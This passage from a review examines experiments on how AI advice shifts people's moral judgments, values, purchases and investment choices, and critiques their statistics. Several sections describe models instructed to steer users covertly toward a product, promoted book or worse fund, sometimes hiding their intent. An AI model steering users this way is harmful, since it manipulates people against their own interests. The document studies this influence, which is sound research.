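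There is some evidence of a similar change in real clinics. Vicente and Matute describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues think the clinicians had guessed the model's criteria and adopted them unintentionally. The clinicians would then have learned a rule, which would have improved their decisions if the criteria were good.

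### When people's judgments train the next AI

Carry-over can also affect AI systems, because developers train many of them on human judgments. As an invented example, suppose people label 52 of 100 ambiguous faces as sad. A program trained on their labels exaggerates the tendency and labels 60 as sad. People who have seen its answers then label 55 as sad on their own, and their labels go into the training data for the next program. This loop requires only that the program exaggerate the bias in its data and that people keep some of the bias they pick up from it.

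In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) reported a feedback loop in experiments with 1,401 people. Interacting with biased AI systems made people's own judgments more biased, and the effect was significantly larger than when people interacted with each other. Glickman and Sharot attribute the difference partly to AI systems' tendency to amplify biases and partly to how people perceive AI. The experiments tested perceptual, emotional and social judgments, which are very different from a decision that someone talks through with a language model.

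### Two studies that disagree about how long a shift lasts

Two 2026 experiments did use language models and measured changes in people's moral leanings and values. Most of the change remained after two weeks in one experiment but had largely disappeared by the next task in the other.

In the first experiment of *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, 124 participants judged the same 20 moral dilemmas three times. They first did so alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with a version of GPT-4o before judging it. The model followed deontological principles for some participants and, for others, utilitarian principles, which judge acts by their consequences. Two weeks after that, participants judged the dilemmas alone again.

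Each dilemma asks whether a harmful act is appropriate. In ten "incongruent" dilemmas, the harm brings a greater benefit, so duty and consequences conflict. In ten "congruent" ones the benefit is too small to justify the harm, and both outlooks reject it. Researchers turn the answers into two scores:

utilitarian score = share of congruent harms rejected − share of incongruent harms rejected

deontological score = share of incongruent harms rejected / (1 − utilitarian score)

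Someone who rejects nine of ten congruent harms and five of ten incongruent ones has a utilitarian score of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a deontological score of 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83.

After the conversations, people who had talked to the deontological model had higher deontological scores than the other group (d = 0.90). Two weeks later, the difference was still 0.53. The other group had higher utilitarian scores, by 0.98 at first and 0.73 two weeks later. The experiment had no control group without a model, but practice or boredom should have affected both groups alike, so the difference between them is good evidence that the models had an effect.

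The paper also concludes that the utilitarian shift lasts better than the deontological one, because only the deontological shift faded significantly. The raw scores give little support for this. The deontological group lost 0.23 of its 0.83-point gain, and the utilitarian group lost 0.16 of its 0.84. The paper reports no test of whether those losses differ.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* took 200 participants through three phases in one session, typically lasting 29 minutes. In each phase, they wrote advice about a new dilemma and then rated how much they resembled people with various values. In the second phase, 150 of them first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 first read a fixed AI-written text. The researchers told the models to help people think without recommending anything.

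After the conversations, participants gave values that serve oneself, such as achievement, more weight relative to values that concern others. Compared with participants who read the fixed text, the increase was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, depending on the model. One task later, the differences from the fixed-text group were between −0.06 and 0.08 points. About a third of this change came from the fixed-text group's scores continuing to rise, and the rest came from the other groups' scores falling back.

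| | *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* | *Deflecting the Value Compass* |
|---|---|---|
| Model's role | Reasons from one moral outlook | Helps people think, recommends nothing |
| Dilemmas discussed | 20 | 1 |
| Final test | The same 20 dilemmas | A new dilemma and new questionnaire items |
| Delay | Two weeks | One task later |
| Effect straight afterwards | d = 0.90 and 0.98 | d = 0.37 to 0.51 |
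| Effect at the final test | d = 0.53 and 0.73 | Close to zero |

### Do repeated dilemmas explain the difference?

The delay can't explain why the studies disagree, because the effect that lasted was measured after a much longer delay. The studies could disagree because people remember their earlier verdicts and repeat them. Suppose the person with a utilitarian score of 0.4 talks to the utilitarian model and accepts two more of the incongruent harms. Her score rises to 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If she remembers those two verdicts two weeks later and repeats them, her score stays at 0.6, even if she would judge a new dilemma as she did before the conversation.

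*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* argues that two weeks is long enough to limit the role of memory, and takes the lasting effect as a sign that people internalised the model's arguments. The lasting effect counts against compliance in Kelman's sense, but it doesn't rule out memory. People may well remember whether they decided to sacrifice someone, especially after discussing it. A desire to stay consistent could also explain the effect, since people had made the judgments themselves.

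The paper's second experiment, with 274 participants including a control group without a model, comes closer to testing new items. After the dilemmas, everyone rated 11 proposed policies that the models had never mentioned, such as compulsory organ donation and a ban on owning guns. The paper reports that the deontological model lowered support for the policies by raising people's deontological scores. The utilitarian model had no such effect on any policy.

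This evidence of transfer is weaker than it looks because each figure is an "indirect effect", the product of two numbers. The deontological model raised deontological scores by 0.63, and people who scored one point higher rated a policy guaranteeing freedom of choice on abortion about 0.83 points lower, which gives the reported effect of −0.52 on a seven-point scale. The researchers randomly assigned the model but not people's deontological scores. People who scored high may have already opposed abortion, for religious reasons for instance, in which case raising someone's score wouldn't change their view of the policy.

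A general tendency to say no could also produce this pattern. Someone who rejects most things gets a high deontological score and gives low ratings to policies of every kind. The indirect effects on voting intentions were negative for all 11 policies, including abortion rights, the death penalty and mandatory vaccination. The paper's explanation, a reluctance to take responsibility for change, is possible. Comparing the groups' average policy ratings directly would be a better test of transfer. But participants rated the policies in the same session, so even that comparison couldn't show whether an effect on new items lasts.

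Besides repetition, the two studies differ in whether the models were neutral. One pair of models consistently promoted a moral outlook over 20 discussions, while the other models stayed neutral in a single discussion. *Deflecting the Value Compass* cites research suggesting that neutrality matters. Teng and colleagues found that a five-minute chat with a chatbot set up to change moral judgments still had an effect two weeks later, while neutral chats had none. In another study, a 30-minute exercise designed to make people value helping others had effects that were still detectable after four weeks. The two studies also used different measures, and a verdict on a dilemma may not fade at the same speed as a rating of one's own values.

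The disagreement might also be smaller than it seems. In the moral study, between 59% and 74% of the difference between the groups remained. The same proportion of the average shift in the values study would be 0.22 to 0.28 points. Based on the reported precision, a 95% confidence interval for the shift that remained in the values study, averaged over the three models, would extend up to about 0.25 points. The values study's results therefore make a remainder that large unlikely but don't quite rule it out.

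The values study also found that, only in the last phase, people who had talked to a model became more alike in how strongly they ranked some values above others, though not in which values they put first. None of the five routes obviously predicts an effect that is weak right after a conversation and grows later. Part of the difference between the groups arose because the comparison group had become more varied.

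Repetition is therefore a plausible explanation that neither study tested. A direct test would have people discuss half the dilemmas with a model and then judge all of them two weeks later. If the shift appeared only on the discussed dilemmas, memory or consistency would be the likely cause. If it appeared on both halves, people would have taken something more general from the conversations.

### Attitudes that move without an accepted suggestion

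Research on autocomplete gives some evidence about the consistency route. In experiments published in *Science Advances* in 2026, more than 2,500 people wrote with an AI tool whose suggestions favoured one side of an issue. Their attitudes moved toward that side even when they hadn't accepted any suggestions. These people had no accepted choice to be consistent with, so reading the suggestions may have been enough. (They also decided for themselves whether to accept suggestions, so they may have differed from those who did.)

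*Deflecting the Value Compass* reviews research on biased writing assistants and reports that most people were unaware of the assistants' influence and that warnings didn't reduce it. An interactive assistant also changed attitudes more than the same suggestions did as fixed text, which suggests that writing with the tool adds to the effect of reading its suggestions.

The *Science Advances* experiments show that an effect can spread from a piece of writing to the writer's opinions. They measured attitudes immediately, so they don't show that the effect lasts until the writer next makes a decision alone.

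### Better decisions that did not transfer

Carry-over could also be useful, if people learned to avoid a mistake after a model had pointed it out. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), tested this with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. Participants faced scenarios that usually produce well-known biases. One group had no AI, a second could consult a chatbot based on Google's Gemini, and a third had to message it before answering. A fourth also had to message the chatbot, but this version asked questions to encourage reflection instead of giving answers.

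One scenario tested the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people stick with a plan because they have already paid for it. Participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then learned that a better room was available free. Without AI, participants were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel if they had paid £300 than if they had paid £30. Among those who had to consult the ordinary chatbot, the difference was 16 points. The reductions in the other two AI groups weren't significant.

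Having to consult the ordinary chatbot also reduced two other biases. In one scenario, a taxi driver took the more reliable route to the airport and happened to arrive late. Without AI, the late arrival made people 32 points more likely to switch to the worse route, but it made them only 10 points more likely to switch if they had to consult the chatbot. In another, participants saw a number they knew was random, either 100 or 50,000, and then estimated how many babies are born in the US each day. The higher number raised the median estimate by about 24,000 without AI and by 2,000 with the chatbot. In a test of moral consistency, only the reflective chatbot made a significant difference.

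The chatbot made one bias worse. Some participants choosing a magazine subscription saw an extra option, a decoy that was clearly inferior to the most expensive one. The decoy reduced the share choosing the cheapest option by 10 percentage points without AI and by 30 among those who had to consult the ordinary chatbot. The chatbot sometimes recommended the most expensive option even after explaining that the decoy pushes people toward it.

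BIT then removed the chatbot and gave everyone two new problems. One offered gym memberships, with or without a decoy. The other asked whether they would see a film after reading terrible reviews, when they either had or hadn't already bought a ticket. The sizes of the decoy and sunk cost effects didn't differ significantly between the groups.

People who had learned to ignore money already spent should have been less swayed by the cinema ticket. But they had discussed sunk costs only once, in a different setting, whereas participants in the tissue experiments had seen the same mistake ten times. The advice about the decoy was also too muddled for anyone to learn a useful rule from it.

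The test could also have missed a moderate effect. The chatbot's effect on the hotel decision was 13 percentage points, with a standard error of 4. If half of that effect had carried over to the cinema question, and the estimate there was equally precise, the experiment would have had less than a 40% chance of detecting it. BIT gives no figures for the follow-up problems, so readers can't tell how large an effect would still be consistent with the results.

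Dropout rates also differed between the groups. Only 65% of people assigned to the reflective chatbot finished, compared with 94% of those without AI. Those who stayed may have been more patient or more interested in AI. BIT acknowledges that, in the worst case, uneven dropout could explain some of the differences it found while the chatbot was available. It could equally have hidden a difference in the follow-up.

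### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

If carry-over were strong and widespread, people's judgments in general might have become more like those of language models since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for this shift on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. For each of 179 questions, it compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after the start of February 2023.

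Forecasts did move toward the answers that three language models gave to the same questions. But forecasts should also move toward the truth as news arrives, and the models' answers tend to lie in that direction too. Spiro separated the two with a regression:

change in forecast = a + b × (outcome − earlier forecast) + c × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and c measures any extra movement toward the models. The estimate of c was 0.023, which wasn't significantly different from zero. If the crowd's forecast was 30% and the models' forecast was 60%, that would be a shift of 0.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the shift in this example could be as large as 2.2 points. The analysis had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found.

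A more serious problem is that none of the models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) had come out by February 2023. Forecasters could have consulted only earlier models, which may have given different answers. Spiro also couldn't observe who had used a language model, so this doesn't test what people do when they work alone after using one.

Metaculus forecasters are also unusually good. Their average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model, so they had little reason to defer to the models. The site's forecast is a kind of median, so it would barely move if a minority copied a model's answers.

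A second analysis compared the pattern of errors across five topics, such as technology and health. Before ChatGPT, the crowd overestimated events in much the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. Afterwards, the correlation was −0.28. The change wasn't statistically significant, with only five topics, one of which had only six questions from the later period.

The correlation was already high before ChatGPT, when forecasters couldn't have learned their errors from it. Spiro suggests that the models learned these errors from people. A researcher who looked only at later forecasts and found the same correlation could easily have mistaken it for the influence of language models.

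## Experiments that vary the recommendation to separate reasoning from deference

The Metaculus crowd shared the language models' errors before ChatGPT existed, so a resemblance between people's choices and a model's answers doesn't by itself show that the model influenced them. Experimenters can get better evidence by randomising which option the model recommends, whether the recommendation carries any information, what reasons come with it, or whom people believe it comes from. Each comparison rules out only some of the explanations for why people accept a recommendation.

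### Which option the model recommends

If a coin toss decides which of two options a model recommends to each person, people who already preferred either option are spread evenly between the groups that see each recommendation. Prior preference then can't explain why the groups choose differently, but good reasons, deference, anchoring and conformity still can.

In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), participants talked to a shopping assistant based on GPT-4 and then made a hypothetical choice between two products. The researchers had instructed the assistant to ask about participants' preferences and subtly favour one product, without lying, and they varied which product it favoured. They estimate that about 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant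 had favoured the other product.

This figure comes from comparing groups, since nobody was steered both ways. Suppose 70% of people choose a leather bag when the assistant favours it, and 34% choose it when the assistant favours a fabric one, a difference of 36 percentage points. People who would choose the leather bag either way are in both percentages, so they cancel out. The difference is the share who follow the steering minus the share who do the opposite, so if some people do the opposite, more than 36% follow it. The comparison also can't show whose choices the assistant changed.

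Steering worked on the 61% of participants who noticed it, though less strongly than on the 39% who didn't. This difference doesn't prove that noticing protects people, because someone who firmly wants the leather bag is both harder to steer and more likely to notice that the assistant keeps praising the fabric one.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 participants chose a real eBook from a large catalogue and could receive it afterwards. The researchers randomly picked a fifth of the books to promote, so about 20% of choices would be promoted books if promotion had no effect. Some participants used a search engine, while others talked to one of five language models. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were promoted, or zero if the participant noticed no promotion.

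| How the researchers promoted the books | Chose a promoted book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Model listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Model tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Same as the third row, but the model hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

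The second and third rows differ only in what the model wrote. If the persuasion didn't put anyone off picking a promoted book, about 44% of the people who picked one in the third row (26.8 / 61.2) would have done so without being persuaded.

Participants could then keep their book or take $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues argue that people would readily have given up their books if the persuasion had produced only superficial compliance. But the offer tests whether someone values the book at more than a dollar, not whether she prefers it to the one she would have found alone. A participant who deferred to the model would also keep the book if she trusted the model to pick a good one.

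The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and repeated the offer. The share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions, compared with 1.2 points in the search condition. About a third of people in the persuasion conditions had first kept their book, so roughly one in seven of those changed their minds. They may have relied on the model's impartiality or resented the manipulation.

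### Advice for the worse of two funds

People's tastes in books differ, so the experiment can't show whether a participant ended up with the wrong one. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, therefore used a choice with a right answer. Participants decided how much of 100 units of experimental money to invest in each of six periods, and then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value. Fund B took 6 units and 3%. Whatever the index did, the final value was proportional to

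(payment − commission) × (1 − management fee)

For payments of 50 units, this gives 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 for fund A and 44 × 0.97 = 42.7 for fund B, so A is better. For payments of 100, it gives 89.2 for A and 91.2 for B. Fund B is better for payments above about 67 units.

Some investors chose a fund without advice, and others first talked to a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini or to another person. The researchers randomly decided which fund the adviser should promote and paid the human advisers a commission for succeeding. The table shows the share of investors who chose the better fund.

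| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrally presented chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the investor's bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised this share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one.

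When the chatbot was right, it persuaded 65% of the investors who would otherwise have chosen the worse fund. When it was wrong, it persuaded 46% of those who would otherwise have chosen the better one. These percentages should have been equal if a fixed share of people deferred and everyone else ignored the chatbot. Investors may have spotted weaknesses in the wrong arguments. Those who would have chosen correctly may also have been surer of their choice, and so harder to persuade.

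On their own, most people chose fund B, even when A was better, perhaps because B's management fee looked lower. When the neutral chatbot promoted A to investors for whom A was better, it persuaded 64% of those who would have chosen B. When it promoted A to investors for whom A was worse, it persuaded 45%. Since the chatbot was promoting the same fund against the same common preference in both cases, the difference suggests that the actual merits of the recommendation had some effect. The test isn't clean, though, because investors had set their own payments, and those for whom A was worse were more financially literate.

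Investors also had little to lose by deferring. Under the experiment's payments, choosing the worse fund cost them less than 9 pence on average, so working out the fees could easily have taken more effort than it was worth. Investors most commonly sent the chatbot a single message. People might check more carefully with their real savings.

All these results come from deliberately slanted models. Such a model can present only the arguments that suit its instructions, such as fund B's low management fee, so someone who weighs every argument she reads can still reach the wrong conclusion without deferring. The experiments therefore show how much a model's operator could influence its users, not how thoughtlessly people accept recommendations in general. When the researchers asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it answered correctly in 99% of 1,000 test cases.

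### Whether the recommendation carries information

Neither good reasons nor justified trust in the adviser can explain why people follow a recommendation that they know is random.

*Beyond social influence* (Arroyos-Calvera, Lohse and McDonald, 2024) tested such recommendations in two experiments with 1,280 people. Participants made 12 choices that affected real payments. In some, they divided money between themselves and someone else, for example by choosing either 100 units for themselves and 40 for the other person, or 80 for themselves and 55 for the other person. In others, they divided money between two other people or chose between a riskier and a safer lottery.

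One group of participants saw no recommendations. A second group saw recommendations from a computer and read that it was equally likely to recommend either option. A third group read that the computer recommended options that had been popular with earlier participants. The researchers excluded people who couldn't say how the computer produced its recommendations, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the results.

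Recommendations of both kinds generally shifted choices between dividing options by about 5 to 10 percentage points. Recommending the riskier lottery reduced choices of the safer one by 6 to 11 points. Recommending the safer lottery had little effect, but 91% of people chose it without a recommendation, so there was little room for an increase.

In the first experiment, participants saw the recommendation after making an initial choice, and in the second they saw it while making their only choice. The timing made no significant difference. The comparison is useful because a desire to stick with an initial choice could have hidden some of the recommendation's influence in the first experiment.

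The effects of random and popular recommendations differed significantly in only one comparison, in which people divided money between two other people. Arroyos-Calvera and colleagues conclude that researchers may overestimate conformity if they attribute the whole effect of social information to conformity. That conclusion is fair, but their results don't establish that popularity adds nothing. In the analysis of all the tasks together, the random recommendation's estimated effect was about a third smaller than the popular recommendation's for the fairer or safer option, and almost identical for the other option.

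People might follow a random recommendation for several reasons. Someone who barely cares which option she chooses may use it to break the tie. Someone else may anchor on the recommended option. A third person may want to keep more money and feel less responsible for doing so if a computer suggested it. People may also feel that they should follow recommendations.

A follow-up experiment with 481 people tried to distinguish these explanations. Some participants saw a randomly chosen option labelled as a recommendation, while others saw one that was only highlighted. If the label made no difference, a norm of following recommendations would not be needed to explain the effect. Across all tasks, the label significantly strengthened the pull toward the more selfish, less equal or riskier option. Neither recommending nor highlighting the opposite option had a significant overall effect, so the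 evidence for a norm is limited to recommendations that favour selfishness, inequality or risk.

Highlighting alone changed some of participants' choices between payoffs for other people, which could be anchoring, but had no clear effect when their own money was involved. The evidence on whether people use recommendations to avoid responsibility is inconsistent. In the follow-up, participants followed random recommendations to be selfish but not to be fair, as they would if they wanted an excuse, but participants in the first two experiments had done the reverse. People on the receiving end did, however, say that a selfish choice was more acceptable if the computer had recommended it.

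These experiments used no language model, but they give a rough idea of how much influence a recommendation can have when it offers no information or argument. The fund chatbot moved choices by 24 to 29 points, several times as much as a random recommendation usually did. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the mere presence of a recommendation probably doesn't explain most of the chatbot's effect.

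### Random recommendations that people think are real

Experimenters can also pick a recommendation at random without people knowing it. In *Investigating Mere-Presence Effects of Recommendations on the Consumer Choice Process* (Köcher, Jannach and colleagues, 2016), 164 people chose one of 18 backpacks in an invented online shop, and 239 chose one of 24 hotels. Half of each group saw a randomly selected item marked as a recommendation. The choices were hypothetical, and most participants were students.

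The paper reports that 6.7% of participants chose the recommended backpack and 3.8% the recommended hotel, close to the 5.6% and 4.2% expected by chance. But people tended to choose items similar to the recommended one. When the recommended backpack weighed between 1.7 and 2.8 kg, the chosen backpacks averaged 2.26 kg, compared with 2.60 kg when it weighed between 2.9 and 4.0 kg. Price and the hotels' distance from the city centre followed the same pattern, but the hotels' star category did not.

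The reported acceptance rates may be too low. They correspond to 11 of all 164 participants and 9 of all 239, but the paper's statistics imply that only about 81 and 120 of them saw a recommendation. If the researchers divided by all participants, the true rates were about 14% and 8%, roughly twice what chance would produce.

The resemblance is a sign of influence that neither the acceptance rate nor the switch fraction would detect, since a person can reject the recommended backpack and still buy a heavier one because of it. Köcher and colleagues call this anchoring. They also mention that people may have trusted the shop to recommend sensibly and so felt safer with something close to a recommended item. The recommendation was random and carried no real information, but participants didn't know that and could still believe it did.

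### Guessing what the researcher wants

Experimenter demand, where participants guess what the researchers expect and behave accordingly, is another explanation for these results. Someone who reads that a computer chose a recommendation at random may conclude that it is shown because the researchers want her to follow it, and so she does. Arroyos-Calvera and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish experimenter demand from a norm of following recommendations, because both would make the word "recommendation" more influential.

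Experimenter demand can lead people to follow a recommendation because they think the experimenter wants them to, whatever they believe about the options or the adviser. If demand caused much of a recommendation's effect in a laboratory, people might follow the same recommendation less at home. Demand can also reduce the effect, since someone who suspects a test of gullibility may reject advice she would ordinarily have taken.

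Real consequences make demand effects less likely but don't eliminate them. A participant who gives up 20 units to follow a recommendation loses something by cooperating, but the 9 pence at stake in the fund experiment is a small amount to give up to be helpful. Hiding the purpose of the experiment is another safeguard. In the book experiment, only 22.3% of participants in the main persuasion condition reported noticing any bias, which means few of the others could have been trying to confirm that the bias worked. They may still have felt that they were supposed to use the chatbot's suggestions.

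In the steering experiment by Werner and colleagues, participants who recognised the steering followed it less than those who did not. This is a further hint that participants did not choose the favoured product to please the researchers, since that motive should have made those who noticed the steering follow it more. However, the comparison has the problem of prior preferences described above.

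A researcher can directly test whether participants follow a recommendation because they think she wants them to. She tells some participants that she expects people to follow it and tells others that she expects people to ignore it. If the two groups' choices barely differ, participants' vaguer guesses about her wishes probably didn't cause the original effect.

### What reasons come with the recommendation

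When an experiment changes only the reasons and keeps the recommended option the same, prior preference and the influence of the recommendation alone should be equal in every group. A difference between the groups then shows that people responded to something in the reasons.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) applied this test to everyday dilemmas in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. In one, a man has agreed to sell an old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. In their third experiment, 663 people rated what should be done on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic option). They then asked "AdviceAI", which was really GPT-4o, about their own problems and got useful answers. Finally, AdviceAI recommended the selfish option in the original dilemma, and they judged the dilemma again.

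The recommendation came in three versions of similar length. One gave sensible reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. Another gave no reasons and restated the dilemma instead. The third gave absurd reasons, including that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell for too little.

The recommendation without reasons moved people 7 points toward the selfish option, while the absurd one moved them 7 points away from it. Giving sensible reasons had no significantly greater effect than giving none. Landes and colleagues conclude that people were deferring to the recommendation as long as nothing about it looked obviously wrong, an attitude they describe as "this advice seems good enough".

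This conclusion is partly right, but good reasons may still have helped. Based on the averages, the recommendation with good reasons moved people about 10 points, 3 more than the recommendation alone. A 95% confidence interval for that difference, calculated from the published test statistics, runs from about −1 to 7 points. At the upper end, adding good reasons would have doubled the recommendation's effect.

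Some of the 7-point shift without reasons may also come from something other than deference. That version reminded people of the $300 offer. A control group that read the restated dilemma without a recommendation would show how much people shift just by thinking again, but the experiment didn't include one.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, since published as *Justification optional*, also found that justifications made no difference. Its 1,269 participants judged a single dilemma about sacrificing someone. The researchers suggest that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, people may accept it to avoid making the decision, and a better argument would add little.

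Those results seem to conflict with the book experiment, in which persuasive text more than doubled the share choosing promoted books. But the persuading model both recommended those books and argued for them, while the comparison model only listed them first. Much of the increase could have come from the recommendation rather than the arguments. To separate the two effects, the experiment would have needed a third model that endorsed the promoted books without giving reasons.

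### How to interpret good and bad reasons

The table gives the simplest reading of four possible results. "Bad" here means that a careful reader would find the reasons weak.

| Effect on choices | Simplest reading |
|---|---|
| Good reasons move people most, bad ones least | People weigh the reasons |
| Good, bad and no reasons work equally well | People defer regardless of the reasons |
| Good reasons and none work equally well, bad ones fail | People defer unless something looks wrong |
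| Good and bad reasons both work better than none | People respond to having reasons, or can't tell which are good |

If people respond differently to good and bad reasons for the same recommendation, that is evidence of reasoning, because someone who looked only at the recommendation would respond the same way to both. Absurd reasons make this a very easy test, however, since most bad advice from a language model looks much more like good advice. A person can notice a remark about sentient laptops, and take it as a sign that the program is broken, without thinking about promises or money.

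The effect of persuasive bad reasons is harder to interpret. Suppose the fund chatbot tells investors to choose B because its management fee is only 3%. One investor may accept this because it sounds financial. Another may compare 3% with 9% and fail to consider the commission. The first defers and the second reasons badly, but both choose the wrong fund, and both would probably have been less persuaded by a recommendation without reasons.

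Letting people check the argument could help to separate reasoning from deference. A researcher could give some investors a calculator that shows the final value of both funds. Those who had been reasoning should use it and change their minds, while those who had deferred would have little reason to open it. Good reasons can also persuade people by making the adviser seem competent, as may have happened with the robotic voice in the AI-conformity study. A preference for good reasons therefore doesn't prove that people are judging the matter for themselves.

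People also care about an adviser's reasons when they choose whom to ask. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) varied an adviser's decision and its reasons separately. For example, someone who values family above all might hear from three AI advisers about a promotion that would take time away from her children. One says to turn it down to be with her children. Another says to turn it down to remain free for a better offer. The third says to accept it because the money will help her look after her children.

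The 121 participants read such replies to eight dilemmas, from advisers tailored to each participant's answers on a values questionnaire. They most often chose the adviser that shared their values but reached the opposite decision. It received 40% of choices, about 8 percentage points more than the adviser that matched both their values and their decision, and 10 points more than the one that matched only their decision. This preference weakened when participants considered using the advisers for new tasks. They rejected all three advisers 12% of the time when choosing one to consult and 38% of the time when choosing one to act on their behalf.

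Park and colleagues measured which adviser people chose, not whether they accepted its advice. A participant might have chosen the third adviser because it offered an argument she hadn't considered, and still have turned down the promotion. Park and colleagues also inferred which decision people favoured from their values, but people can decide differently from what their values suggest. The study therefore shows that people notice and care about reasons, but they could still ignore those reasons when they decide.

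### Whom people think they are listening to

The last comparison keeps the recommendation and its reasons the same and changes only the apparent source. If people respond differently to identical text, their beliefs about the adviser must be affecting them. If they respond the same way, the text may have persuaded them, or they may be deferring equally to both sources.

In their first experiment, Landes and colleagues showed 189 people advice written by GPT-4o. Half read that it came from ChatGPT, and half that it came from Frederick Shields, who has a PhD in philosophy. Judgments were at least 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after altruistic advice, and the label did not significantly change this gap. But the experiment was too small to rule out a large difference. The 95% confidence interval for the label's effect on the gap extends about 9 points in one direction and 13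 in the other.

Participants nevertheless considered the philosopher more reliable than the model. University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* likewise reports that people trust AI moral advisers less than human ones, based on four studies with 2,604 people. Even when participants agreed with an AI's decision, they expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a person. People's stated opinions of an adviser therefore poorly predict how much it will influence them.

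A label can also fail because people don't believe it. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications from people and language models and guessed which were which. They were right more often than chance, but less than 75% of the time. Some of Frederick Shields's readers may have suspected that a machine wrote his advice, which would make the two groups more alike than the researchers intended.

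The fund experiment tested a label that should have made people more cautious. Some investors read that their bank provided the chatbot and that another participant, representing the bank, would get a bonus depending on their choice. They followed its recommendations as much as investors with the neutral chatbot did. The conversations were live, so the wording wasn't identical, but both chatbots had nearly the same instructions. Investors didn't know which fund earned the bonus, but a chatbot that promotes whatever pays the bank gives little information about which fund is better, so anyone deferring to it had good reason to stop.

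In the book experiment, "Sponsored" labels with a warning didn't significantly reduce the share of people choosing promoted books either. The share was 5.7 points lower, but going by the published standard errors, the true reduction could be as large as 12 points. The low detection score of 35.1% suggests that many people either overlooked the labels or didn't connect them with bias in the model's advice.

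Comparing a real human adviser with a real model can't isolate the effect of the source, because the two also write different things. In Greubel and colleagues' study, the chatbot influenced investors more than human advisers did, but it also wrote longer messages and mentioned fees more often. The researchers had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, and the ratings accounted for most of the difference in one version of the analysis. This suggests that the difference came from the content rather than the source, but the same model wrote the chatbot's advice, so it may have favoured its own style.

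The second experiment by Landes and colleagues varied the adviser's track record instead of its name. AdviceAI gave some of the 490 participants sensible answers to their questions and gave others useless ones, such as recommending daily interpretive dance for a team whose members weren't doing their share. All participants then received the same kind of sensible-sounding advice on a dilemma they had already judged.

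The adviser's poor record lowered people's trust but not their response to the advice. Selfish advice moved people about 18 points whether the record was good or bad, and altruistic advice moved them 6 points when the record was good and 11 when it was bad. This is consistent with people being persuaded by the reasons, since a good argument is still good when it comes from an unreliable adviser. But the third experiment found that recommendations also moved people without reasons. A combined experiment could test whether people need either reasons or a good record, by giving them a bare recommendation from an adviser with a poor record. If it still moved them, neither the adviser's arguments nor its record could explain the effect.

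## Telling deference from prior preference in the data

Comparing the later choices of people who accepted a recommendation with those of people who declined it can show a large lasting effect even when the recommendation had none.

### Why people who accept differ from people who decline

Suppose a model recommends option A to 1,000 people, and the recommendation has no effect on any of them. Half prefer A and choose it with probability 0.8 each time they decide. The other half prefer B and choose A with probability 0.2.

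Of the 500 people who like A, 400 choose it, and so do 100 of the 500 who prefer B. The model seems to have persuaded 500 people, but four-fifths of them liked A all along. When these 500 choose again without the model, the share choosing A is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Of the 500 who declined, only a fifth like A, so their share is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

The gap of 36 percentage points exists only because the people who accepted A tended to like it already, even though it looks like carry-over. If the researcher had randomly assigned who saw the recommendation and compared everyone who saw it with everyone who didn't, 50% of each group would have chosen A.

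The comparison is no better when the recommendation has an effect. Suppose it raises the two probabilities to 0.9 and 0.6 while people can see it, but has no effect afterwards. Then 750 people accept it, and 60% of them prefer A. Those who accepted it choose A 56% of the time later, and those who declined still choose A 32% of the time. The gap shrinks to 24 points even though the recommendation is more influential, because many people who prefer B now accept it.

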